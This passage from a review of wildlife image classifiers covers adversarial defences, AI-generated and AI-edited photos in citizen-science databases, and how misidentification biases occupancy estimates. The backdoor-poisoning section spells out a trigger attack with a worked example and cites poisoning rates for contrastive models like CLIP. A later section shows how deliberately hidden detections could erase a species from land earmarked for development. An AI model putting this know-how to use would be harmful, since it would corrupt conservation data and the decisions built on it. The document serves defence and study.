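The shift also differs from the one in camera-trap photographs. Between a clear recording of one bird and a noisy forest, much of the change is in signal quality, and a network that relies less on faint details may cope better. In camera-trap photographs, the misleading clue can be as obvious as a palm tree. An attacker with a small ε can't remove a palm, so adversarial training is unlikely to stop the network from learning to associate palms with porcupines. Cropping the animal out of its background, or pasting it onto new ones as Zhong and colleagues did, addresses that problem more directly.

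It is unclear how much of the bird classifiers' gain came from training against attacks. Heinrich and colleagues chose their training budget on a separate dataset from the Powdermill Nature Reserve. There, training against label attacks with ε = 0.1 raised ConvNeXt's precision from 0.47 to 0.56, but a budget one hundred times smaller raised it to 0.53. AudioProtoPNet also got about 70% of its gain at the smaller budget. Changes that small barely affected even the undefended networks in the later tests, so part of the improvement may come from disturbing the weights during training, which the ordinary training in the comparison did not include.

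Heinrich and colleagues found that datasets with a larger shift tended to gain more. The rank correlation was 0.75 for training against embedding attacks and 0.43 for training against label attacks. With only seven datasets, correlations this large could easily arise by chance.

To settle the question, someone would have to train the same camera-trap classifier three times: normally, with disturbed weights only, and with full adversarial training. They could then compare the three versions on unaltered and attacked photographs from cameras not used in training. If the second version did as well as the third at new sites, ecologists who only want better accuracy could train without the attacks.

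### Training on degraded photographs

A less demanding approach is to degrade the training photographs at random. *Degradation-based augmented training for robust individual animal re-identification* (Polychronou, Adam and colleagues, 2026) tested this on models that recognise individual animals from their spots, stripes or scales. These models search a catalogue of known individuals for the animal in a new photograph and rank the likely matches. The study used 18 datasets with about 100,000 images of 13,000 animals.

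During training, the software blurred images, reduced their resolution, added noise and compressed them as JPEG files, with settings chosen at random. In the formula for adversarial training, this replaces the worst change within a limit ε with an average over changes that a camera might plausibly make. This method needs no extra gradient calculations, and the changes can be much larger than a small ε allows.

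The researchers first showed that poor image quality affects some species far more than others. A normally trained model ranked the right individual first more than 90% of the time for tigers, for giraffes and zebras, for cows and for macaque faces. After the most severe artificial degradation, that rate fell below 32% for tigers and for giraffes and zebras, but only to about 70% for cows and macaques. Training on degraded images narrowed these differences but slightly reduced accuracy on clean photographs, mostly for datasets on which the original model already did poorly.

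For a more realistic test, experts rated 7,582 underwater photographs of sea turtles by how clearly they showed the facial scales. On the least clear group, the new training improved the rate of correct first matches by about 8.5%. A version that also trained on artificial bad photographs gained roughly another 7%. A second network, which had learned what bad turtle photographs look like, generated these images. That version used a different network design, but the researchers report that the artificial photographs also helped when they compared models of the same type.

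This is better evidence of everyday reliability than the bird study, because the poor photographs are real and the gain on them is fairly large. It is very weak evidence about attacks, because Polychronou and colleagues tested the models on degraded photographs rather than deliberate attacks. Such training may still help a little against attacks, as random alterations did in Corso and colleagues' best runs, but a project that needs to resist attackers would have to measure that separately.

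### Defences applied when the model is in use

Retraining is a particular problem for large general models such as CLIP, because it can damage what they have already learned. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (Xing, Zhao and Sebe, 2025) measured that damage on 16 datasets of everyday objects, pets, scenes and other subjects. CLIP's accuracy averaged 61.5% on unaltered images and 2.7% under a ten-step attack with ε = 1/255. After adversarial training on a separate set of images, three versions of CLIP were 20.0% to 28.8% accurate under attack, but only 40.3% to 51.0% on unaltered images.

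Further training alone caused some of that loss. When the team trained CLIP further on the same set without attacking the images, its accuracy on the 16 datasets still fell to 55.8%. A wildlife project that adversarially trains a general model on one region's photographs might therefore lose accuracy elsewhere because of both the extra training and the attacks used in it.

Xing and colleagues instead alter each image before classifying it, without changing the model's weights. They found that adding a little random noise to an attacked image moved CLIP's embedding less than adding it to an ordinary image did. If the embedding hardly moves when noise is added, their software makes a small change to the image, chosen to push the embedding as far as possible from where it started. This often moves the image out of the region where the attacker had put it. If the embedding moves normally, the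 software adds only the random noise.

With this defence, average accuracy under attack rose to 39.2%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell only to 59.8%. On photographs of cats and dogs, the closest of the 16 datasets to wildlife, accuracy under attack rose from 1.0% to 57.9%. A larger attack budget of ε = 4/255 reduced the average to 20.6%. Random noise alone, even when four times as large as the attack, raised average accuracy only from 2.7% to 3.9%.

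These figures look better than those for adversarial training, but they come from an easier test. The attacker had CLIP's weights but did not know that the software would alter the image afterwards. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that attacks designed specifically for similar defences have got around them on other models. An attacker who knows about the noise check could look for a change that gives the wrong label and makes the embedding respond to noise as an ordinary photograph's would.

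Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, argue that earlier defences of this kind do not hold up against strong attacks. Their method uses a different warning sign: the embedding of an attacked image changes inconsistently as the software gradually filters out certain frequencies, such as fine detail. They report an average improvement of 18.1% over the best previous method, under a version of projected gradient descent that sets its own step size. Although strong, this is a general attack rather than one designed around the defence. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) treats it as established that the response to noise can reliably separate attacked images from clean ones, but that reliability could disappear once attackers try to imitate the normal response.

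Camera-trap projects can't safely assume that an attacker doesn't know about their defence. They share their software, and a defence built into a public tool such as SpeciesNet would be as easy to download as the weights. A project could keep its own settings private, which might stop someone who had prepared images on the standard version, but it should still test the defence against an attacker who has a copy of everything. The defence's extra calculations would also slow down the sorting of millions of photographs, especially on a field laptop.

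## AI-generated and AI-edited photographs in wildlife databases

Adversarial training and similar defences help a classifier keep giving the right label, but they cannot protect against a convincing photograph of an animal that was never there, because "leopard" is the right label for a fake leopard. An expert who checks the photograph may well agree with the classifier, and the false record then stays in the database.

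Image generators have made AI-generated and AI-edited wildlife photographs easy to make, and some have turned up in wildlife databases. The known cases come from websites where the public posts sightings, not from camera-trap surveys. Two of the largest such websites are iNaturalist and eBird, the Cornell Lab of Ornithology's site for bird sightings. Photographs submitted to eBird go into the Macaulay Library, an archive that researchers have used in hundreds of papers.

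### Animals that did not exist

In November 2025, a photograph of a willow tit at a bird feeder appeared on a Scottish birdwatching site. The species is extremely rare in north-east Scotland, and the sighting caused excitement on social media. As Ryan reports in *The Creatures Born From Code*, the ecologist Alexander Lees noticed that the bird's feet and beak were deformed and recognised the picture as AI-generated. He thought it was almost convincing enough to fool some ornithologists.

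Kris Anderson, an independent mantis specialist, found a similar fake on iNaturalist. A user had posted an image of a dead leaf mantis and said it came from a tropical forest in Malaysia. Anderson, who has made more than 26,000 identifications on the site, had never seen its head shape, antennae or body pattern. iNaturalist no longer shows the image.

It was the second AI-generated mantis Anderson had written about in six months. His first paper, *Synthetic Species* (2026), called on the International Commission on Zoological Nomenclature, which sets the rules for naming animals, to ban AI-generated images in taxonomy. Users of iNaturalist's forum pointed out that he seems to have published it in a journal he runs, and that it describes one observation rather than a study. The paper therefore doesn't show how common such fakes are.

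In *Revisiting the debate*, Campos, Oliveira and colleagues (2023) made nine pictures with the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney and used an online questionnaire to test whether people accepted the generated animals as real. They received 621 responses, on a scale from 1 ("completely false") to 5 ("real, only processed"). Six of the nine pictures averaged about 4. The most convincing one imitated a camera-trap photograph of a white leopard with horizontal stripes. No such animal exists, but 82% of respondents rated the picture as real and only 3% as fake.

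The questionnaire contained no real photographs for comparison, so some of the high ratings may come from people who would have accepted any picture. Campos and colleagues also didn't record which respondents knew about wildlife. A leopard specialist would presumably reject a white leopard with horizontal stripes at once, but would find far fewer clues in a fake image of an ordinary-looking leopard in a place where leopards are rare.

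Nobody has established why anyone posted the willow tit or mantis pictures, and a fully generated picture is not necessarily a hoax. A contributor to the forum discussion *Article on AI generated image(s) on iNat* explains that people who failed to photograph an animal sometimes post a generated picture of what they think they saw. Others may have copied an image from the internet without knowing that it was generated. Only a deliberate fake is adversarial, and it is usually meant to fool the person who checks the record rather than a model. Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, generated pictures specifically to make a classifier name the wrong animal.

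### Real birds with altered features

Lees believes that people alter real photographs much more often than they pass off generated ones as sightings. He and his colleagues discussed both problems in *Citizen science platforms must mitigate against the threat of generative AI*, a July 2026 commentary in *Nature Ecology & Evolution*. Their main example is a photograph on iNaturalist that seemed to show a red-winged blackbird in central Brazil, far from its North American range. The bird was an epaulet oriole, which is common there. The photographer had asked an AI tool to make the picture "look better", and the tool had added blackbird features.

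Lees and colleagues reproduced the error by giving Google's Gemini 3 another photograph of an epaulet oriole, from the Macaulay Library, with the prompt "make this look better". The result looked almost exactly like a red-winged blackbird. In the caption, which eBird reproduces in its policy on edited media, they write that the picture "would be expected to fool" expert ornithologists and image classifiers, which is a prediction rather than a measured error rate.

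Ordinary editing changes the brightness or colour of what the camera recorded, but a generative editor redraws part of the picture. Where the original is blurred or something hides the bird, the editor has to invent the missing detail. It probably fills in whatever was common in its training images, which could explain why an oriole turned into one of North America's most familiar birds. Digital Camera World's *Wildlife photographers' "obsession" with image quality could be detrimental to birding research* points out that editing apps don't always make clear which kind of change they make.

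AI editing can introduce errors small enough to miss. In eBird's example of a grasshopper sparrow, an AI "enhancement" replaced the food in the bird's bill with a false lower bill and added a dark stripe beside the throat that many sparrows have but this species lacks. *AI-generated images and their impact on birding* describes a test in which Photoshop convincingly removed a rock in front of a black redstart but drew feathers under the tail that were wrong for the species. The edited picture would mislead anyone using it to study how much red those feathers have.

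An edit that accidentally misrepresents an animal can damage a database as much as a deliberate fake, but it is easier to prevent. Most photographers who use an AI tool to sharpen a picture of an oriole would presumably stop if they knew it might make the bird look like another species, while someone inventing a sighting would ignore the warning.

### How common are they?

Lees and colleagues have found several hundred suspect images in the Macaulay Library, iNaturalist and the Brazilian site WikiAves, according to The Next Web's *A rare bird appeared in Brazil. AI had put it there*. On iNaturalist, about 1,400 of more than 610 million images are flagged as AI, or roughly one in 436,000. The Irish Examiner's *AI-altered images on birdwatching forums are putting research at risk*, a reprinted Guardian report, gives the same total.

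These counts include only the images people have noticed, so the true numbers must be higher. The Next Web reports that roughly 600 of the flagged images, over 40%, are marked as fully generated. If Lees is right that altered photographs are much more common than generated ones, users are missing or not reporting a large share of the alterations.

An economist-style approach would be to look for the effects of fakes in the records themselves. Xinming Du tried something like this with eBird data from Brazil in *Assistive AI and Data Manipulation in Citizen Science*, a working paper that users quote at length in the iNaturalist forum discussion. Du looked for rare species reported in places where they are unlikely to live, and compared 2017–2020 with 2021–2025, the period the paper treats as the AI boom. New pairings of a rare species with a sparsely forested municipality rose from 1,047 in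 the first four years to 1,574 in the next five:

1,047 / 4 ≈ 262 per year

1,574 / 5 ≈ 315 per year

The yearly average therefore rose by 20%. The harpy eagle, for example, a large raptor of continuous rainforest, had no records in municipalities with less than 5% forest cover before 2021. Records then appeared in several with less than 2%, and eBird's automatic filters accepted them without sending them to an expert.

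The passages quoted on the forum don't show whether the photographs were generated or stolen, or whether the suspicious records had photographs at all. Most eBird sightings don't need one, and one critic questions why anyone would fake a photograph for a record that nobody had questioned. The dates also cast doubt on AI generation, since DALL-E 2 and Midjourney were not yet available to the public in 2021.

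Forum users also suggest more ordinary causes, such as an influx of beginners after the pandemic or people trusting a wrong answer from an identification app. One user who reviews eBird records in Brazil often sees visiting birdwatchers start a list at their hotel and leave it running all day as they drive between forests, so the software maps forest birds to a town. Unless Du's full data show otherwise, this mistake seems more likely than image generation to explain many of the eagles.

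### False records before image generators

People have faked wildlife records for centuries. In the early 1700s, the London chemist James Petiver described a yellow butterfly with a blue moon on each wing, and Linnaeus included it in a book in 1763. The entomologist Johann Christian Fabricius later found that someone had added the moons by hand to a common brimstone. The discussion *Article on AI generated image(s) on iNat* mentions the Hastings Rarities, rare birds that someone falsely presented as British finds in the late 19th and early 20th centuries, a fraud that took decades to prove.

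Bad photographic evidence had also reached scientific journals before anyone blamed AI. Campos and colleagues report that a 2022 survey of rare Mediterranean species included a goblin shark based only on a picture taken by a member of the public on a Greek beach. Specialists objected to the gill slits, the missing teeth and the body's proportions. The researchers who had published the record replied that the animal might be an embryo, then retracted both the record and the reply.

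False records can be submitted without a photograph. In *Assessing veracity of web-based citizen science projects*, Streby and three anonymous coauthors describe creating 196 eBird accounts and submitting lists of birds that nobody had seen. eBird's filters compare each sighting with the species expected at that place and time of year. The database accepted all 19,295 expected sightings included in the final analysis and 27 of the 93 that fell just outside the expected range or season.

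Streby and colleagues conclude that eBird's checks reject true but unexpected records, but they can't show this directly because they submitted no true records. They also left out 102 of their original 195 unexpected sightings to meet compliance requirements. Their results show much more clearly that a person can invent a sighting of a common bird in its usual range just by typing it in. A fake photograph is mainly useful for a surprising record that reviewers will question.

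The sceptics on the forum make a good case that few people have a reason to go to that trouble. iNaturalist pays nothing for sightings, and an invented one has to fit the season, the habitat in the background and the user's other posts. They worry more about students who must post a certain number of sightings for a class. But a reverse image search, which can sometimes find the original of a stolen photograph, can't expose a newly generated picture this way because no original exists.

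### Flags and proof of origin

iNaturalist's *What should I do if I find an artificially generated image* explains that any user can flag a picture as "Artificially Generated Content", which hides the picture and downgrades the sighting to "casual". For altered photographs, users can vote on whether the evidence accurately depicts the organism or scene, and a sighting that fails the vote also becomes casual. Australian Photography's *Researchers warn AI could be undermining wildlife photography* reports that iNaturalist excludes these sightings from the data it shares for research, including with the Global Biodiversity Information Facility (GBIF), which combines species records from around the world.

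A hypothetical attacker could also misuse the flag to hide a genuine photograph of a protected animal. Users in another forum discussion, *Gemini 3.5 Flash & Species Accuracy*, confirm that anyone can apply the flag. The observer would probably notice and object, but someone might download the data first.

eBird distinguishes more finely between kinds of editing. Cropping, normal colour correction and moderate sharpening are acceptable, while AI "enhancement" and removing a branch are not. Curators can give a photograph one of two tags. "Over-edited" leaves it public with a warning about its reliability. "Artificial" hides it from everyone except the contributor and Cornell's staff. Repeated violations can make a user's whole account non-public. eBird admits that curators could find changes like those to the grasshopper sparrow very hard to detect.

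Cameras store the time, camera model and settings in a photograph's file as EXIF data, which can help a little in detecting fakes. eBird asks contributors to preserve this data, but free software can copy it from one file to another, so checking it detects only careless fakes.

Content Credentials, also called C2PA after their technical standard, are harder to forge. The camera or editing program attaches a digitally signed record of where the image came from and how it has changed. If someone alters the picture or the record without adding a valid new signature, the old signature no longer matches. According to a user in the iNaturalist forum discussion, some recent Pixel and Samsung phones add credentials, as do Photoshop and the main image generators, but few ordinary cameras do. The same user says that iNaturalist strips them from photographs during upload.

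An attacker can also remove the credentials by taking a screenshot. Since most genuine photographs still have no credentials, their absence proves little. Even valid credentials don't guarantee that a photograph shows a real animal, because a camera could correctly sign a photograph of a fake leopard on a computer screen.

### From a database to a training set

Wildlife databases supply the training images for many classifiers. According to eBird's policy, the bird identification app Merlin Photo ID is trained on media from the Macaulay Library, and inaccurate media affect the app's accuracy. Projects also share images. For example, a photograph on iNaturalist can pass to GBIF once other users have agreed on the species, and GBIF supplied much of the training data for BioCLIP 2.

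The harm an altered picture does in training depends on its label. If the photographer of the Brazilian oriole had kept the right name, the training set would contain a picture that looks like a red-winged blackbird but is labelled "epaulet oriole", which would push the classifier towards confusing the two. If users relabelled it "red-winged blackbird", the label would match the picture, and the classifier would learn little that was wrong about the bird's appearance. Software that also uses location would still wrongly learn that red-winged blackbirds live in central Brazil.

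Generated pictures could also teach a classifier a misleading cue. If a database had very few real photographs of a species and many generated ones, the classifier might learn to identify the species by the unnaturally smooth texture of the generated feathers, much as Gómez and colleagues' network apparently learned to associate grey pictures with hyenas. This is unlikely to matter for a common species because so few images have been flagged.

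Generated images can be useful training data. Polychronou and colleagues improved recognition of sea turtles in real, unclear photographs by adding artificial ones to their training data. They knew which photographs were artificial and which turtle each one showed, but researchers using a database with undetected fakes cannot be sure of either.

### Backdoor poisoning

A deliberate attacker can do more with a few training images than lower a model's accuracy. In backdoor poisoning, the attacker adds images that all contain a particular mark, called the trigger, and gives them all the same wrong label. The trained model behaves normally on ordinary images but gives the attacker's label when the trigger is present. If *x* is a photograph, *y* its correct label, *t* the trigger and *y\** the attacker's label, the attacker wants a model *f* such that

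f(x) = y, but f(x with t) = y\*.

Suppose an attacker contributes photographs of many species, all labelled "domestic dog", with a small orange disc pasted on each animal. The disc is the only thing these pictures have in common, so the easiest way for the network to lower its loss on them is to learn that an orange disc means a dog. The attacker can later paste the disc onto a photograph of a leopard to make the network label it a dog. A test on ordinary photographs won't reveal the problem, because none of them contains the disc.

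The poisoning rate is the share of training images that the attacker controls. In experiments on other kinds of image, attacks can succeed at very low rates. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, needed only about 50 poisoned images to attack face recognition with a success rate above 90%. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, attacked models that, like CLIP, learn from pictures and captions. They created a working backdoor by poisoning 300 of 3 million training images (0.01%), and needed to poison only three (0.0001%) to change the label of one picture chosen in advance.

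At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, an attacker would need to poison 6,500 of SpeciesNet's 65 million training images. For a model built for the Australian Wildlife Conservancy, which Ryan says was trained on 1.1 million images, the same rate would be 110 images. These comparisons are rough because the experiments used different models and it is unclear whether the share or the absolute number of poisoned images matters more. An attacker might need very few images to target a regional version of SpeciesNet fine-tuned on a few thousand local photographs.

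People verify the labels of many wildlife photographs, whereas captions collected from the web usually aren't checked individually. A verifier who saw an antelope labelled "domestic dog" would probably correct the label. But researchers have developed backdoor attacks that keep the correct labels, so verification makes poisoning harder but doesn't rule it out.

Nobody appears to have reported a wildlife model with a backdoor, or one that lost accuracy because of generated or altered photographs. Lees and colleagues are concerned about what could happen to training data as such images accumulate.

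### Public uploads and camera-trap networks

Far fewer people can add photographs to a camera-trap project than to iNaturalist, where anyone can open an account. Edits that mislead by accident are also less likely, since people don't retouch thousands of camera-trap photographs to make them look better.

The camera's fixed position also gives a project more to check. A fake leopard has to match the trees and shadows in photographs the same camera took minutes earlier and move plausibly through every frame of a burst. An attacker with access to the files could paste a generated animal into real empty frames, which would preserve the background, but the animal's lighting and size would still have to be right. A project could also ask for the memory card, while iNaturalist usually has only the copy the user uploaded.

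But fewer people look at camera-trap pictures. A surprising bird on iNaturalist attracts specialists like Anderson, who may examine it for pleasure, while a camera-trap photograph may get a single glance or none. Camera-trap pictures are also often dark and blurred, which could hide deformed feet and beaks like those that gave away the willow tit.

Someone who works on a survey can add a convincing fake more easily than a member of the public can, because they have real backgrounds to work with and know which photographs people will check. A project can make this harder by having someone outside the survey team compare notable records with the original memory cards and the neighbouring frames.

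## What misidentified images do to population estimates and conservation decisions

Wrong labels matter to conservation when they change the figures ecologists calculate from them, and some figures are more sensitive than others. Species richness, the number of species recorded at a site, needs only one correct label per species, so a single false label can make it wrong. Occupancy is similarly sensitive because it depends on whether a species appeared at a site at all. An activity pattern, which shows when during the day and night a species is active, needs many detections spread over 24 hours, so one wrong label affects it less.

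Most tests of classifiers measure only accuracy. In Kenya, Nepal and Gabon, however, researchers calculated ecological measures from both experts' labels and a network's labels, then compared the results. They studied ordinary errors, not adversarial attacks.

### Surveys in Kenya and Nepal

*Deep learning-based ecological analysis of camera trap images is impacted by training* (Bevan, Pantazis and colleagues, 2026) used 82,300 images of 47 species from the Maasai Mara, a Kenyan savannah, and 40,308 images of 29 species from dry forest in and around Nepal's Bardia National Park. The researchers trained networks on some of the images and calculated the ecological measures from others, ignoring labels with confidence below 70%. They left out birds, domestic animals, groups of look-alike species and species with fewer than 20 test images, so the final comparison covered 20 mammal species in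 Kenya and eight in Nepal.

The team changed one part of the training at a time. They tried three sizes of ResNet and a newer network, ConvNeXt-T. They shrank the training set in steps to 1% of its original size. They gave between 1% and 50% of the training images a wrong label, usually a species that iNaturalist users often confuse with the right one.

The choice of network made little difference to the ecological results. Estimates of species richness stayed close to the experts' figures until more than 10% of the training labels were wrong, after which the estimates were too low. They also fell when the training set was cut to a quarter of its size in Nepal, or to a tenth in Kenya. Activity patterns changed little with 10% wrong labels or half the training data. With more wrong labels or less data, the networks mostly overestimated daytime activity. Meliane, Holmes and colleagues (2026)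 also warn that false positives can substantially bias activity patterns.

Results for individual species were less reassuring. Bevan and colleagues used occupancy to study how animals respond to people. In Kenya they measured how occupancy changed with distance from settlements, farms and other development, and in Nepal they compared occupancy in the national park with that on unprotected land.

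| Species | Training images | Result from experts' labels | Result from networks' labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elephant (Kenya) | 549 | Higher occupancy far from development | Same, even with 10% wrong training labels |
| Eland (Kenya) | 407 | Higher occupancy far from development | Effect not found |
| Chital (Nepal) | 8,715 | Higher occupancy in the park | Same |
| Grey langur (Nepal) | 391 | Higher occupancy in the park | Same |
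| Sambar (Nepal) | 265 | Higher occupancy in the park | Found by some networks |
| Nilgai (Nepal) | 185 | Higher occupancy outside the park | Never found |

A manager in Nepal who had only the networks' labels would not have learned that nilgai, a large antelope, did better outside the park, and might have neglected the unprotected land. In Kenya, labels from many of the networks gave strong evidence that hippopotamuses avoid development, although the experts' labels gave little evidence either way. Acting on the networks' labels could restrict people without helping hippopotamuses.

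Labels from the team's standard network did not show that the sambar, a large deer, prefers the park, but labels from some networks with much worse training did. As the training got worse, the networks labelled a growing range of other species as sambar, and these false records probably happened to form the right pattern. Anyone who judged the networks by this result alone would have picked a poorly trained one.

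Classification accuracy would not have reliably predicted errors in the occupancy results either. The two were only weakly related when the team changed the network or the training set size, and unrelated when the team added wrong labels.

The study probably understates the problem for a new project. The training and test images came from the same cameras, so the networks weren't tested on unfamiliar sites. The comparison also excluded any species missing entirely from a network's labels.

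### A test at new sites in Gabon

In *Robust ecological analysis of camera trap data labelled by a machine learning model*, Whytock, Świeżewski and colleagues (2021) tested their network on 23,868 images from 227 camera sites in Gabon that had supplied no training data. It labelled 77.6% of the images correctly. Discarding labels with a confidence below 70% removed about a quarter of the images. With a cut-off above 70%, the activity patterns of the four species they studied no longer differed significantly from those based on experts' labels.

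Occupancy estimates based on the network's labels were accurate for three of the four species. With a cut-off of 90%, they explained 91% of the variation between sites in the experts' estimates for leopards and 82% for both golden cats and forest elephants, but under 10% for chimpanzees.

False labels may explain the poor occupancy estimate for chimpanzees better than missed animals, the cause Whytock and colleagues suggest. Of the images the network labelled "chimpanzee", 16.5% showed something else, compared with 4% for golden cats, whose occupancy was estimated well. At the 70% cut-off, the network found 88% of the chimpanzee images but only 78% of the golden cat images. Missing data probably contributed too, because agreement was much better when the team removed the same images from the experts' data.

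### Why one false record can outweigh many missed animals

An animal can live at a site and never walk past the camera. Ecologists allow for this with an occupancy model. They divide the survey into repeated periods, or "visits", which were five days long in the Gabon study, and note whether the species appeared in each one. Katsis, Rhinehart and colleagues, in *A comparison of statistical methods for deriving occupancy estimates from machine learning*, write the standard model in this form:

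zᵢ ~ Bernoulli(ψ)

yᵢⱼ ~ Bernoulli(p zᵢ)

In the standard occupancy model, *zᵢ* is 1 if the species occupies site *i*, which has probability ψ, and 0 otherwise. The variable *yᵢⱼ* is 1 if the species was recorded at site *i* on visit *j*, and 0 otherwise. Each visit has probability *p* of recording the species if it occupies the site, and zero if it doesn't. The model therefore assumes no false positives and treats a site as certainly occupied after a single record. USGS's *Modeling false positives* points out that machine classification necessarily produces some false positives.

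Suppose a species is absent from an entire region. Each of 100 sites yields 1,000 photographs of other animals, and the classifier wrongly gives 0.1% of them this species' name. The chance of at least one false record at a site is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

If a classifier wrongly reports an absent species in 0.1% of photographs, a survey that takes 1,000 photographs at each of 100 sites would falsely record that species at about 63 of them. A longer survey would make the problem worse, with false records at about 95 sites if each had 3,000 photographs.

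The occupancy model then adds to the error. If the 1,000 photographs come from ten visits of 100 each, every visit to every site has about a 9.5% chance of producing a false record. A real species that lived everywhere but was hard to detect would produce the same data. The model therefore estimates *p* at about 0.095 and occupancy at close to 100%.

Missed animals do much less damage. If a species is present and the survey detects it with a probability of 0.3 on each of ten visits, the chance of finding it at least once is

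1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97.

If errors halve the detection probability to 0.15, it is still

1 − 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.80.

The model can also correct for the remaining loss. Suppose the species occupies 60 of 100 sites but is recorded at only 48 because the detection rate has halved. The model estimates *p* from how often the species is detected again at the sites where it has appeared. It then uses *p* to calculate that the survey would miss a fifth of occupied sites, and dividing 48 by 0.80 gives the correct figure of 60.

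An attacker needs to get only one false image into the records to make a species appear present at a site, but hiding a species that is there takes far more work. To cut the chance of finding it from 97% to 10%, the attacker would have to suppress about 96.5% of the detections, and each detection may involve several bursts of photographs.

For very rare animals, this difference almost disappears. If the detection probability is 0.02 per visit, ten visits yield at least one detection at only 18% of the sites the species occupies, and 91% of the sites with detections have exactly one. Hiding that detection removes the animal from the site's history. Rare animals are also the most likely to affect land decisions.

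### Errors that somebody chooses

The survey with 60 occupied sites shows why random errors are a poor guide to deliberate ones. At a detection probability of 0.3, the ecologist would expect 180 detections. Losing a random half of them (90) did not bias the estimate.

Suppose an attacker instead picks 12 of the sites where the species appeared, all on land that a company wants to develop, and hides every detection there, only about 37 in total. The species still turns up on about three visits in ten at the remaining occupied sites, so the model still estimates *p* at about 0.3. At that rate the survey would almost never miss the species at an occupied site, so the 12 sites look empty. Estimated occupancy falls from 60% to about 48%, and the map shows no animals on the land the company wants.

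An attacker who chooses the sites can also make a species appear at more of them with the same number of misidentified images. In the survey of the absent species, the classifier mislabeled about 100 of 100,000 photographs as that species, but these covered only 63 sites because some sites had several. An attacker could cover all 100 sites with the same number of errors, or make the species appear at 12 chosen sites with 12 errors. Those 12 errors would lower the classifier's overall accuracy by about 0.01 percentage points.

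The experiment with wrong training labels has a similar limitation. Bevan and colleagues spread the wrong labels evenly across species, but they acknowledge that real errors would probably cluster in particular species or in night-time images. They also cite evidence that networks cope better with evenly spread errors than with concentrated ones. Randomly mislabelling 10% of the Kenya training set would mean changing about 5,300 images, which would be an inefficient way to poison the data. An attacker who wanted the network to overlook eland could mislabel all 407 eland images, only 0.8% of the training set. None of these researchers tested such an attack.

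### Confidence cut-offs and expert review

A project's simplest safeguard is to discard labels below a confidence cut-off, but this also discards records of real animals. In Gabon, without a cut-off, the network's species count rose by 0.93 for each extra species that experts found at a site, but with a 90% cut-off it rose by only 0.75. In Kenya and Nepal, wrong training labels lowered the networks' confidence, and the 70% cut-off then removed some of the rarer species. Bevan and colleagues suggest a separate cut-off for each species.

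A confidence cut-off does not remove wrong labels that score above it, and Whytock and colleagues note that malicious attacks can make the confidence scores unreliable. The cut-off also makes a leopard easier to hide, since the attacker only has to push the score for the correct label below it.

Expert review works much better against false records. A reviewer who checks every record of a rare species before it enters the analysis will remove most ordinary mistakes. They will also catch misidentifications caused by small pixel changes, but might miss a convincing fabricated photograph.

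Checking classifier output by hand need not take much time, because an occupancy model needs only one genuine record per visit. Katsis and colleagues tested this on sound recordings of black howler monkeys from 58 sites in Belize. Their classifier scored every four-second clip. In the simplest version, a person listened only to the highest-scoring clip from every third day, or ten clips per site. With these checked clips, the standard occupancy model gave an estimate close to the team's best one, which came from checking 4,829 clips chosen in several ways.

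Howler monkeys are easy to detect because their calls carry for more than a kilometre. Katsis and colleagues recommend the method for species that are readily detectable and have an accurate classifier, and a leopard that passes a camera once a month may not qualify. An attacker could also flood a site with high-confidence false detections. The expert would reject them all but might never reach the real ones further down the list.

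Expert review of records also can't recover an animal that the software has filed as blank.

### Random audits

Whytock and colleagues advise projects to check random samples of labels regularly. These checks are good for detecting when a classifier has started to confuse two antelope species, but poor for showing that false records are rare enough for an occupancy model.

A classifier's false-positive rate for an absent species would have to be about 0.005% or lower to keep that species from appearing at more than 5% of sites with 1,000 photographs each. To be 95% confident that the rate is that low, a project would have to check roughly 58,000 photographs of other animals and find no false records of the species. Checking the records that decide whether a site counts as occupied takes far less work.

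Audits are more useful for the blank folder. Suppose someone opens 50 photographs at random from a site's blank folder of 700. If 15 of the 700 show a leopard, the chance of opening at least one of them is about 67%. If only a single burst of three frames shows a leopard, the chance is 20%. A project could also run a different detector over the blank folder and have a person check whatever it finds. That would need little labour, and an attack prepared on MegaDetector might not work on the other detector.

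Human reviewers can make mistakes too. Whytock and colleagues' network identified a red duiker, a small antelope, in a frame so dark that experts had labelled it blank. The duiker became visible when the researchers brightened the picture.

### Occupancy models that allow false positives

Statisticians have also changed the occupancy model itself. Katsis and colleagues describe the simplest version, the Royle-Link model, which gives unoccupied sites their own chance of a record:

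yᵢⱼ ~ Bernoulli(p₁₁zᵢ + p₁₀(1 − zᵢ))

On a single visit, *p₁₁* is the probability of recording the species at an occupied site, and *p₁₀* is the probability of falsely recording it at an unoccupied one.

This version can describe the absent species correctly, with an occupancy of zero and a *p₁₀* of 0.095. But an occupancy of 100% and a *p₁₁* of 0.095 fits the same data equally well. Ecologists usually add the condition that *p₁₁* must be larger than *p₁₀*, which rules out some misleading solutions, but not this one. Telling the two solutions apart requires information from outside the unchecked labels.

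Verified records can supply the information needed to account for misidentification. *Improving occupancy estimation when two types of observational error occur* (Miller, 2011) combined uncertain detections with a subset that could be treated as free of false positives. Models that allowed for misidentification had more statistical support for two of the three frog species studied, and sometimes gave substantially different occupancy estimates. Monchy, Etienne and Gimenez found that adding prior information about the identification process also reduced bias.

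In the howler monkey study, these models matched the accuracy of simple expert checking only under certain conditions, and their results depended on choices such as the confidence cut-off. Katsis and colleagues found no reliable way to make those choices in advance.

These models also offer limited protection against an attacker. Katsis and colleagues assumed that false positives were equally likely at every site, which is reasonable for many ordinary errors. The model could then rightly give little weight to a single false record at a chosen site. But an attacker who adds a false leopard on three visits out of ten reproduces the pattern of a real one. Hidden animals are no easier to recover, because this version of the model still treats a lack of records at a site with good detection as evidence of absence.

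### Missed animals and people in alert systems

A survey with ten visits has several chances to detect an animal, but a poacher may walk past a camera only once. If the classifier misses the poacher in that photograph, rangers may not go out.

The choice of detector matters more in an alert system than in a survey. In Fergus's African test, detectors that located and named animals in a single step found nothing in about a quarter of the photographs, compared with 1.6% for a system built on MegaDetector. Two of the Kenyan projects that use his software, including one that opens a water valve for elephants, run one of these detectors. Fergus suggests they consider switching. All the test photographs showed animals, so the test did not measure how often the detectors would miss a person.

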